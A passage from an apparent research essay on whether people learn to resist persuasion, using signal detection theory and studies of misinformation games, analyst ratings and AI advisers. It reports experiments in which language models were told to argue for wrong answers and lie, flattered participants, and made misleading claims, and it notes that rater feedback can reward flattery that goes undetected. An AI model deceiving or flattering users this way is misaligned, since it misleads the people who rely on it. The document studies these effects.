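People made the decisions in these examples, and some of them knew what they were hiding. The argument is more worrying when software makes the choice, because there may be no internal email showing that anyone meant to hide a tactic. In RLHF, for instance, raters who mark down obvious flattery would train a model to avoid it, but they would also reward any flattery they mistook for good judgment. Researchers could test the argument directly by following a large set of automatically optimized messages for several years and checking whether readers become worse at identifying the tactics in them.

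A tactic that survives optimization isn't necessarily manipulative, because optimizers also keep things that people recognize and like, such as clear writing and money-back guarantees. A hidden tactic may also be weaker than an obvious one. For example, a slightly warmer tone might go unnoticed and sell hardly anything. The argument implies that obvious tricks will become rarer among tactics that work, but not that an effective hidden trick always exists to replace them.

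### Tactics that have to be noticed

Some tactics can't be hidden because they work only when people notice them. On Zomato, labelling a listing as an advertisement brought the restaurant more calls. Sahni and Nair think this fits the theory that advertising signals quality. Diners may take the advertisement as a good sign because a restaurant is unlikely to pay to attract people who won't come back. A restaurant that disguised its advertisement would lose this advantage, so an optimizer that maximized calls would keep the label.

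This protection is weaker for most other tactics, because they require people to notice the message but not the seller's intent. A shopper has to see a countdown timer for it to hurry her, and Nora has to hear the clerk's compliment for it to please her, but both tactics work better when their targets don't recognize them as sales techniques.

Still, other people can point to a timer or a compliment. A friend who used to work in the shop can explain the compliment, and a journalist can reload the page to see whether the timer restarts. Someone can find an omission only if they know the missing fact from elsewhere. Finding a slight slant in a chatbot's tone would require comparing a great many answers, and each user normally sees only their own.

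## Telling misleading messages from honest ones, or distrusting both

Someone who suspects a slant in a chatbot's answers but can't find it may decide to trust all of its answers less. She will then accept fewer of them, whether true or false. If audiences mostly learn to resist persuasion this way, they also become harder to inform.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Helping people spot misinformation* (Stafford) traces it to Second World War studies of radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applies it to headlines. True messages seem more credible to a reader on average, but impressions vary, so some false messages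 seem more credible than some true ones. The reader accepts any message whose credibility passes a cut-off, called the response criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average credibility of true messages and that of false ones, measured in standard deviations.

Researchers can calculate both from H, the share of true messages a person accepts, and F, the share of false ones:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

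criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. A sensitivity of 0 means the person can't tell true messages from false ones. A positive criterion means she tends to reject messages, and a negative one means she tends to accept them. The formulas assume that the credibility of true and false messages follows bell curves of equal width.

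Suppose a reader accepts 80 of 100 true messages and 50 of 100 false ones. After some bad experiences, she might distrust all messages a little more, or she might get better at telling true messages from false ones.

| | True accepted | False accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion | Correct if half are false | Correct if a tenth are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 50 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 65% | 77% |
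| After general distrust | 60 | 28 | 0.84 | +0.16 | 66% | 61% |
| After real learning | 80 | 28 | 1.42 | −0.13 | 76% | 79% |

*Invented figures. Acceptances are out of 100 messages of each kind.*

Either way, she now accepts 28 false messages instead of 50, so a study that showed her only false messages would find the same improvement. A study that counted only her total acceptances could also miss the difference. After real learning, she accepts 108 of the 200 messages, down from 130. But the total would also fall to 108 if milder general distrust led her to accept 70 true messages and 38 false ones. Most of the evidence about advertisements and headlines consists of response rates, which could fall for either reason. To tell learning from general distrust, researchers have to know which messages were true.

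General distrust does little harm in the table when half the messages are false. When only a tenth are false, it cuts her accuracy from 77 per cent to 61, because she rejects so many true messages. Most people are probably closer to the second case, since they see far more reliable news than misinformation.

Even a comparison of true and false messages can mislead if researchers subtract one average from the other. In later work, Higham and other colleagues warn that this difference depends partly on the criterion, meaning how readily a reader accepts any message. A credulous reader who accepts 95 true messages and 79 false ones has the same sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, as a more cautious reader who accepts 66 and 34. But the difference is 16 messages for the first reader and 32 for the second, so a lesson that only made people more cautious could appear to double their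 sensitivity.

### Investors and inflated ratings

Some audiences correct for a source's bias but still listen to it. Stock analysts tend to rate shares too favourably, particularly when they work for a bank that helped the company sell its shares. In *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) examined trading on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts published their ratings. They treated large trades as coming from institutions, such as pension funds, and small trades as coming from individuals.

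| Analyst's rating | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy |
| Buy | No unusual trading | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No unusual trading |

*Reactions to ratings, from Malmendier and Shanthikumar.*

Large traders seem to read each rating as one step worse than stated, while small traders take it literally. If every analyst exaggerated by one step, the order of the ratings would still be informative, and this adjustment would recover all the information in them. Raising one's criterion would then be the right response.

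The bias varies somewhat, though, and large traders allow for that too. In an earlier version of the work, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar report that large traders discounted favourable ratings more when the analyst's employer had a stake in the company's share sale. Small traders did not make this distinction, and they earned lower returns than they should have.

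Even if small investors don't know which bank sold which company's shares, they could still notice that analysts often say "hold" when they mean "sell". They may not notice because they get too little useful feedback. A fund that follows thousands of ratings can check them against later prices, whereas someone who loses money on one share can't tell biased advice from bad luck. But the study doesn't follow individual investors over time, so it can't show that large investors learned from experience. They may have hired people who already knew not to take ratings literally, or the funds that did take them literally may have gone out of business.

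### Training people to spot misinformation

Psychologists have tried to teach ordinary readers what the large traders know. Inoculation theory holds that exposure to weakened examples of manipulation builds resistance to it. The theory's best-known application is *Bad News*, a free browser game in which players run a fake news operation and win followers with six techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. In early evaluations, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before, which could reflect either of the changes in the table. Some of the evaluators had collected ratings of true headlines but left them out of the main analysis.

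Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five published studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about Covid. They measured sensitivity as the chance that a person rates a random true headline above a random false one, which is 50 per cent for someone guessing. In one experiment, that chance rose from 73 to 75 per cent among *Bad News* players and from 70 to 71 per cent among people who played Tetris instead. The *Bad News* players also became more inclined to call headlines false, moving from 0.07 to 0.24 on a scale from −1 (accepting everything) to +1 (rejecting everything), while the Tetris players barely changed.

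Most of the other experiments gave similar results. In the largest, with 13,564 players, sensitivity rose from 88 to 91 per cent, but the experimenters had invented the false headlines and taken the true ones from major news events, which many players would have recognized. In an experiment on *Go Viral!*, sensitivity also rose by about three points, but it rose by two among people who had played Tetris instead.

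Researchers outside the group that developed *Bad News* have mostly found general distrust too. For *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four student teams in Canada each repeated one of the original experiments with more true tweets. Among the 353 participants, those who played the game lowered their belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51. Their ability to tell the two apart did not detectably change.

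An experiment with about 1,000 people in India had been a striking exception, with a moderate gain in sensitivity. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and gave half of them the sets in reverse order. Sensitivity did not improve. The sample was large enough to detect a gain the size of the original one, though not a very small one.

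Like games, other lessons about misinformation can also make people doubt true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Compared with a control group that saw none of these, Americans who saw ordinary news coverage of misinformation rated false claims 0.14 points lower and true claims 0.13 points lower, so they became more distrustful but hardly better at telling the two apart. Fact-checks that named the politician responsible did help people tell them apart, lowering ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and of true ones by 0.11.

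Fact-checks that focused on the claim instead of the politician also improved discernment in the United States, but neither the tips nor the news coverage detectably improved it. In Poland, the ordinary news coverage made discernment worse. In Hong Kong, the effects were too small to distinguish from chance. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, both the benefit and the harm had disappeared.

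### The reply from inoculation's defenders

Supporters of inoculation have since answered with a much larger analysis. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and short videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and that neither made people more sceptical overall. The team includes Sander van der Linden, who helped create *Bad News*.

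Stafford finds the analysis rigorous and says it moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He still has doubts because all the data come from the defenders' own research group. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more of them won't remove it. The independent Canadian result therefore deserves more weight than one study in 34 would normally get. Inoculation can probably improve discernment a little with some materials, but it is too early to assume it will do so with the messages people actually see.

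Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that lessons about tactics might breed distrust because the game gives people practice in spotting false news but hardly any in recognizing true news, and because honest writers use some of the same techniques. Suppose 60 per cent of false messages and 50 per cent of true ones use alarming language. A reader who learns to reject alarming messages will reject most of the false ones but also half of the true ones, so the lesson, though accurate, does very little to help her tell them apart.

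Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to prevent this. They identified persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and taught those strategies to some of the 749 American adults in an experiment. People who received the full briefing also read a reminder that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. Everyone then rated a mix of true claims and false ones written by an AI.

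Average belief in the true claims was almost identical with and without the briefing, at about 5.1 on a seven-point scale. The briefing widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance, but by 0.42 points on topics people found unfamiliar. The probability of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76 to 80 per cent. More people dropped out of the longer briefings, so those who finished may have been unusually motivated.

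The reminder made a large difference to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models that Guo and colleagues tested as stand-ins for human readers. After learning the strategies without the reminder, it rated true claims as less believable than before and false claims as no less believable. With the reminder, its ratings of both improved. People who learned the strategies without the reminder showed no such harm.

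Feedback may be a more dependable way to teach selectivity, because it corrects people when they reject a truth as well as when they accept a falsehood. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added feedback exercises to inoculation games. Discernment improved, mainly because people became better at recognizing real news, though Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gain negligible. The result still fits the disclosure game, in which players learned to read silence correctly only after seeing the true numbers. People who take repeated advice from an AI system can also come to follow its false arguments less without rejecting its true ones.

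### Whether people are vigilant by nature

Training may be less necessary if people are already good at deciding whom to believe. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that evolution must have made them so. Listening to others is very useful, but speakers sometimes gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners lost more than they gained, they would stop listening, and speakers would have no reason to talk. Humans should therefore have evolved ways to check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already know.

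Mercier (2020) argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns persuade far fewer people than is commonly believed. One of his examples is Nazi radio propaganda, which increased antisemitism where it was already widespread and backfired where it wasn't. He also thinks that vigilance lets people accept surprising claims when good arguments or trusted sources support them.

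This is a good case against the view that people believe whatever they hear, but it mostly concerns the criterion. The evolutionary argument requires listeners to benefit on average, which they could do by ignoring most strangers. Likewise, a propaganda campaign may fail because people see through it or because they disregard campaigns in general. To find out which, one would have to compare it with an equally unfamiliar campaign that told the truth. If people resisted advice to vaccinate children as much as a false rumour about vaccines, they would be resisting persuasion without distinguishing true messages from false ones.

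Even without training, people usually rate true news as more accurate than false news. But Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay which found that people doubt true news more than they believe false news. Mercier likewise thinks people more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad. This should ease worries about gullibility, but it also means people may ignore sound advice, such as a doctor's.

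Checking content against existing beliefs also leaves readers open to false messages that agree with them. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sensitivity and the overall criterion from myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that suit one's views. A reader with the sensitivity in the table might accept 60 true messages and 28 false ones when they contradict her views, but 90 true and 67 false when they agree with them. An optimizer that kept whatever she accepted would soon produce messages that repeat what she already thought, and her vigilance would hardly slow it down.

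### When approval trains a model

General distrust protects a reader from some falsehoods, though it also makes her reject some truths. It helps much less when her approval trains an AI model, because training depends on how answers are rated relative to each other.

Suppose a rater sees one accurate answer and one misleading answer and picks whichever seems more credible. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance that she picks the accurate one is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. With the sensitivities in the table, she picks the accurate answer 72 per cent of the time at first. General distrust doesn't change that figure, because the formula doesn't include the criterion, but real learning raises it to 84 per cent. The rise from 76 to 80 per cent that Guo and colleagues found is also a gain of this kind, although they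 measured it on news claims, not chatbot answers.

The result is nearly the same if raters approve or reject answers one at a time. At first, the odds of approval are 4 to 1 for an accurate answer and 1 to 1 for a misleading one, so accuracy multiplies the odds by 4. It multiplies them by 3.9 after raters come to distrust all answers, and by about 10 after they learn to tell accurate answers from misleading ones. If raters became generally distrustful, a company would see its approval rates fall sharply and might well conclude that its raters had become more demanding, but the model would have almost the same incentive to be accurate as before.

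Distrust also doesn't help if it lowers every score in the reward model by the same amount k. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the factor e^(βr) then becomes e^(βr) × e^(−βk). The second part is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. Even if raters come to distrust chatbots in general, training will keep producing flattery as long as they still prefer the flattering answer in most comparisons.

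Distrust of a particular style can change which answer wins, because it may lower one answer's rating more than the other's. If raters grow suspicious of confident answers, for example, the model will learn to sound hesitant. This improves accuracy only if misleading answers are more often confident than accurate ones are. Otherwise, confident true answers will start losing to hesitant false ones, and the model will learn to phrase its mistakes more hesitantly.

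## What people learn from repeated advice by an AI system

Someone who asks the same chatbot for advice every day could learn how far to trust it, whatever style it answers in. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four experiments, each participant consulted one adviser five times in a row. When the researchers showed participants the right answer after each conversation, they learned to rely more on good advisers than on bad ones. Without the answers, they relied about as much on an adviser that was always wrong as on one that was always right.

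### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard enough that students got only about half right. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer and to lie if that helped. They told participants that the advisor might not always be correct, but not that it was an AI or that it had been told what to argue.

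Over the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers.

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95 per cent of students whose adviser had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 80 per cent of those whose adviser had been right half the time and 61 per cent of those whose adviser had always been wrong.

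The feedback clearly mattered, but 61 per cent still followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. When a question has only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can choose the other answer. Four in five students followed the adviser that was right half the time, although its advice was no more useful than a coin toss.

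One reason students switched answers in the last conversation is that they had been very unsure about the question. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. Students may also have already had a good opinion of such advisers. Suppose a student trusts a chatbot about as much as if she had checked ten of its answers and found nine right. After she sees four wrong answers in a row, her tally is nine right out of fourteen, or 64 per cent, so following the adviser still seems better than guessing. It would take nine wrong answers in a row to bring her tally below half.

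A good record also made false claims more persuasive. For some students, an adviser that had been right in every earlier conversation argued for a wrong answer in the last one, and 96 per cent of them accepted that answer. They had learned that the adviser was reliable, but this didn't help them notice when it was wrong.

### When nobody supplies the answer

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students but never showed them the answers. The adviser's record then made no difference.

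For the third experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 420 students and randomly chose which of them would see the answers. They also made persuasion harder by having the adviser always argue for the wrong answer in the last conversation, which was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average).

| | Answers shown? | Always-right adviser | Half-right adviser | Always-wrong adviser |
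|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, unsure students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, unsure students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, confident students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, confident students | No | 38% | – | 48% |

*Share of students who adopted the adviser's answer in the last conversation, from Jones and colleagues. The third experiment's figures leave out students who received a one-line hint instead of a conversation.*

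In the third experiment, when students weren't shown the correct answers, the always-wrong adviser was slightly more persuasive than the always-right one, though that difference could easily be chance. When students were shown the answers, the always-wrong adviser persuaded only about a fifth of them. Feedback protected people most when they also had a firm opinion of their own.

Students without feedback had little evidence to learn from, partly because each student's first four conversations covered two questions she had confidently got right and two she had confidently got wrong.

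| | Always-right adviser | Always-wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions she got right | Agrees with her | Disagrees with her |
| Two questions she got wrong | Disagrees with her | Agrees with her |
| What she notices | Two agreements, two disagreements | Two agreements, two disagreements |

Since the participant felt sure of all four answers, she could tell the advisers apart only by the quality of their arguments. Jones and colleagues chose this design because earlier research suggested that people judge advisers partly by whether the advisers agree with them.

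Among students who got no feedback and disagreed with the adviser in the early conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 81 per cent when it argued for the truth and 48 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. Yet those who had heard only false claims trusted it as much in the last conversation as those who had heard only true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

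The students' ratings in the second experiment also suggest this. Those who got no feedback thought the always-right adviser had been wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't act on that impression.

People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people estimated the dates of historical events with advice. Anyone who roughly knows the right century can tell that an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is a poor one. When people choose between only two answers, they can't see how far off the advice is, and a chatbot can also offer a plausible explanation for an answer that looks odd.

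### Mistakes and lies

Feedback shows that an adviser was wrong, but not why. After the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked students how likely it was that the adviser had made mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. Students rated the two explanations about equally likely for the always-wrong adviser, with averages of 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for instructions on a seven-point scale. The researchers had in fact told the model to argue for wrong answers, and it could have answered the questions correctly.

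The reason an adviser gave a wrong answer affects which of its other answers a person should doubt. An adviser that makes honest mistakes will probably make most of them on hard questions, so its answers to easy ones are fairly safe. One that serves someone else's interests may be accurate except where that party has something to gain. Suppose a shopping assistant gets 95 of 100 answers right, and the five wrong ones all recommend the shop's own brand. A customer who checks a few answers at random will probably find nothing wrong and so have little reason to doubt the assistant when it recommends the shop's own-brand kettle.

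### Hints, arguments and human advisers

Half of the students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line stating which answer the AI assistant considered correct. In the last round, these hints changed 17 per cent of answers, while conversations changed 42 per cent.

Feedback had a similar effect on the hints. With feedback, 25 per cent of students followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6 per cent followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. People can evidently learn from feedback whether to follow a source's answers, even if the source never gives a reason. A source that can also argue is more persuasive, which partly makes up for a bad record. The always-wrong adviser that could hold a conversation still persuaded 21 per cent.

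Neither experiment showed an advantage for the truth in the last conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected the truth to be easier to argue for. In the first experiment, the adviser persuaded 76 per cent of students in that conversation when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

The AI did have an advantage when it was right if people were sure of their answers. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from their experiments and estimated that being right made the AI about 1 percentage point more persuasive when participants were 50 per cent confident, and about 17 points more persuasive when they were 90 per cent confident. This was mostly because people who were both confident and correct were hard to talk out of their answers. But participants gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least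 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure, and being right gave the AI hardly any advantage with unsure participants.

Feedback therefore seems to have changed how readily people accepted what one source said (their criterion) without improving their sensitivity to false claims. This still protects them from a source that is always wrong, but it helps much less with one that is usually right, which better describes most chatbots.

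In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, with human advisers. They recruited 386 people online, some of whom had to argue for assigned answers, as the model did. Every adviser was right in either all or half of the early conversations, and everyone who received advice saw the correct answers. Across all the conversations, people's final answers matched GPT-5's 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser's 65 per cent of the time.

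A good record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90 per cent of participants if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the human advisers didn't understand the answers they had to defend, and even those arguing for the correct answer made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Listeners may reasonably give an adviser little credit for a correct answer explained that badly.

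People were also bad at arguing for things they believed to be false. Human advisers who had originally chosen the true answer but then argued for a false one succeeded only 26 per cent of the time in the last conversation. Overall, human advisers persuaded 65 per cent of people when they argued for the truth and 33 per cent when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5's figures were 78 and 63 per cent, a gap that was not quite statistically significant. People who are used to spotting awkward human liars may find that skill less useful with a chatbot, which can argue fluently for both true and false answers.

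Flattery may have helped the models too. Across the experiments, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the AI's first message flattered the participant, even after Jones and colleagues controlled for how the participant opened the conversation. They didn't assign flattery at random, so the link may not be causal.

### A quiz where people caught on

Other evidence suggests people can learn to resist an AI system's false claims even when nobody shows them the answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some took it alone, and the rest discussed each question with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

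For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each won a bonus of 10 pounds. Quiz takers learned the correct answers only in a debriefing at the end, and some questions were forecasts whose answers were not yet known.

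Quiz takers gave the answer Claude was arguing for 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each question after that, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders' success rate did not change. A second study with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, found a similar pattern, with an initial lead of about 7 points that shrank by 0.8 points per question.

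Compliance fell by 1.58 points per question when Claude argued for a wrong answer and by 0.45 points when it argued for the right one, though the smaller drop could have been chance. Over the whole quiz, compliance fell by about 14 points for wrong answers and 4 for right ones.

These figures suggest that people's distrust was selective rather than general. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the questions right, so someone who ignored Claude would have given the answer it argued for about 70 per cent of the time when that answer was true and about 30 per cent when it was false. Actual compliance averaged 89 and 46 per cent, so ignoring Claude would have lowered it by 19 points for true answers and 16 for false ones. If people had simply stopped listening, compliance should have fallen by similar amounts for both. Liu and colleagues don't directly test whether the two declines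 differ, however, so the evidence for selectivity is suggestive.

People could become selective in this way by giving more weight to what they already knew. A quiz taker who half remembers that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle* will answer correctly if she trusts her memory, whether Claude agrees with her or tells her the ship was the *Endeavour*, as it told one participant. But on questions she knows nothing about, trusting herself more would leave her guessing.

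Liu and colleagues also compared compliance before and after someone saw through a false argument, which they defined as staying at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer. Compliance with Claude was 72.6 per cent before and 60.5 per cent after. People who see through false arguments probably know more than others, so they might have complied less anyway. But the same should be true of those who saw through a human persuader, and their compliance barely changed, from 60.0 to 59.1 per cent.

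The contrast with human persuaders doesn't necessarily mean that people learn faster about AI systems, because human persuaders had little influence to lose. They got people to accept false answers only 35 per cent of the time, not far above the 30 per cent expected if everyone had ignored them. If compliance with Claude's false answers declined in a straight line consistent with the reported average, it would have fallen from about 53 per cent on the first question to 39 per cent on the last, still slightly above the 35 per cent for human persuaders.

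### Whether repetition wore people out

Liu and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that quiz takers grew tired of the models' repetitive style. People who keep noticing the same rhetorical devices may start to see them as tactics, which is what Friestad and Wright's model predicts.

The direct measures of repetition give little support to this idea. Claude's vocabulary stayed equally varied throughout the quiz. Of the words Claude used, 44.5 per cent were ones it had already used with the same person, compared with 43.4 per cent for human persuaders. This share grew faster for the humans, even though their influence held steady.

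The main support for the idea is a count of repetitive rhetorical features in each quiz taker's chats, which Liu and colleagues asked a later Claude model to make. The average was 5.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for human persuaders. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders wrote 14, so its chats had far more text that could contain such features. The count also covers the whole quiz, so it can't show whether people reacted more strongly to the repetition as it accumulated.

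The decline was mostly in compliance with false answers. People catching Claude in falsehoods explains this better than repetition does, though repetition may have contributed. If people had tired of Claude's manner, they should also have complied less with its true answers, unless its style differed when it was lying.

### Why one group learned and the other did not

The quiz takers seem to have learned something without feedback, while the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not, probably mainly because the quiz takers already knew many of the answers. Some of the questions were very easy, such as who first landed on the moon. Someone who knows the answer can tell that a confident argument for the wrong astronaut is wrong, so she doesn't need feedback from a researcher.

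The students did not have this advantage. They got about half the questions right, and the researchers made sure that half of the confident answers they discussed early on were wrong, so using their own confidence as feedback would mislead them as often as it helped.

The quiz was also longer and offered money for correct answers. At the rate Liu and colleagues measured, the always-wrong adviser would have lost only about 6 points over four early conversations, a drop that experiments with 35 to 60 people in each group could easily fail to detect. The students may have learned a little, though far less than with feedback.

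It is unclear whether catching an adviser in one error makes people doubt it on other subjects. The quiz takers complied less overall after they saw through a false argument, which suggests that it does, but the students rejected many false claims and still trusted the adviser. The question matters in ordinary use because people can catch a chatbot's errors only on subjects they know something about, and they most need protection on the others.

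Users can get some feedback on a chatbot's accuracy by asking about subjects they know well. A keen gardener might ask when to prune roses before asking about a pension. This is a useful check on general competence, but a model that gives good advice about roses can still give bad advice about pensions. It can also be accurate about both subjects except when a particular company's pension comes up.

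Other feedback comes too late or is hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that whether someone gets a job depends on many things besides the advice she took about her application. People who rate chatbot answers all day without learning which were correct have much the same problem.

### Advice that nobody can mark

People's opinion of a chatbot can also improve with use when they can't check its advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had information from a survey the person filled in, and a third had neither.

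Over five days, participants rated all three versions of the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful, felt closer to them, and became more willing to take their advice. The changes were small, between 0.08 and 0.19 standard deviations per session, but continued throughout. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts.

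The advice may have deserved this growing approval. Akbulut and colleagues didn't vary its quality, and advice about whether to confront a sister can't be checked against a correct answer. Someone who follows it and ends up in a quarrel can't know whether staying silent would have been worse. About one in ten people dropped out after the first session, and they may have liked the chatbot less than those who stayed. Still, approval rose when people had little chance to catch the chatbot in an error, while Claude lost influence in the quiz, where they had many chances.

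Five days is also a short time compared with how long people use these products. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,080 conversations from a four-week study, in which 770 Italian adults talked to one of four language models once a week, each keeping to the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in language models before each conversation, and afterwards reported how much the conversation had changed their views.

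Researchers could use these data to check whether the same people come to trust the models more while being influenced by them less. They couldn't tell whether either change was justified, because Carrillo and colleagues didn't assign some participants an accurate model and others an inaccurate one. The final dataset includes only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered, and those who stayed for all four weeks may have liked talking to AI more than most people do.

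Political arguments are also hard to judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in conversations about British policy. The models changed people's views more than any of the human groups did, apparently because they supplied more information. An AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the debaters.

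Listeners hardly noticed when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who can't detect false claims during a conversation are unlikely to learn that the source is unreliable from that conversation.

### Fading after several months

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 of their participants five to ten months later. In this group, AI had originally shifted opinions by an average of 12.9 percentage points compared with a control conversation, and the effect had fallen to 1.9 points. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

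Nobody tried to persuade these people again, so this drop doesn't show that they had learned to resist AI. Their opinions had mostly drifted back, much as Stafford expected. AI also kept 14 per cent of its original effect, while human persuaders kept only 5 per cent, which is evidence against a learned resistance specific to AI.

Testing whether the first conversation made people harder to persuade would have required a second one, about a new policy. Someone whose opinion drifts back within months may be just as easy to persuade next time, and a campaign with a cheap chatbot could talk to them again the week before an election.

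### Models that have since been replaced

Most of the evidence about learning comes from models that are now old. Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment in February 2025 with a version of Claude from October 2024. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5 in their last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues included newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but did not study whether people learned to resist them.

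An adviser that changes its story gives people an obvious reason for doubt. GPT-5 gave them fewer such reasons than GPT-4.5, which suggests how newer models might affect learning. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for a false answer to one of the questions in the last experiment, it admitted the truth in 4.6 per cent of conversations. GPT-5 never abandoned its assigned answer in 702 conversations, including those in which it argued for the truth. It also flattered people less often, in 8 per cent of comparable conversations compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5, and when it argued for falsehoods it made more statements that were misleading without being strictly false.

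More accurate models are mostly good for users, who get fewer wrong answers, but they could also leave people with less practice at catching errors. Someone who has seen a chatbot give a thousand good answers will have little reason to question the next one, and a few bad answers would hardly change their opinion of the chatbot. However, people have used chatbots for longer now than they had in early 2025, and may notice habits that the quiz takers missed. Repeating the quiz with a current model, and comparing daily users with people who rarely use AI, would show whether that experience makes false arguments less persuasive.

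## Whether people who rate AI outputs adapt

Because developers train models on raters' choices, a rater who learns to discount flattery could protect everyone who uses the next model, whereas a chatbot user who learns to do so protects only herself. For that to happen, raters have to learn from their work, and what they learn has to still have an effect after the several steps between their choices and a new model.

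### What a rater has to learn from

Google's users learned to ignore poor search ads because a bad one wasted their time within seconds. People who rate AI outputs usually don't get this kind of feedback, because they rarely act on the answers they compare. A rater can choose the more appealing of two bread recipes without baking either, and her pay usually doesn't depend on whether the recipe works.

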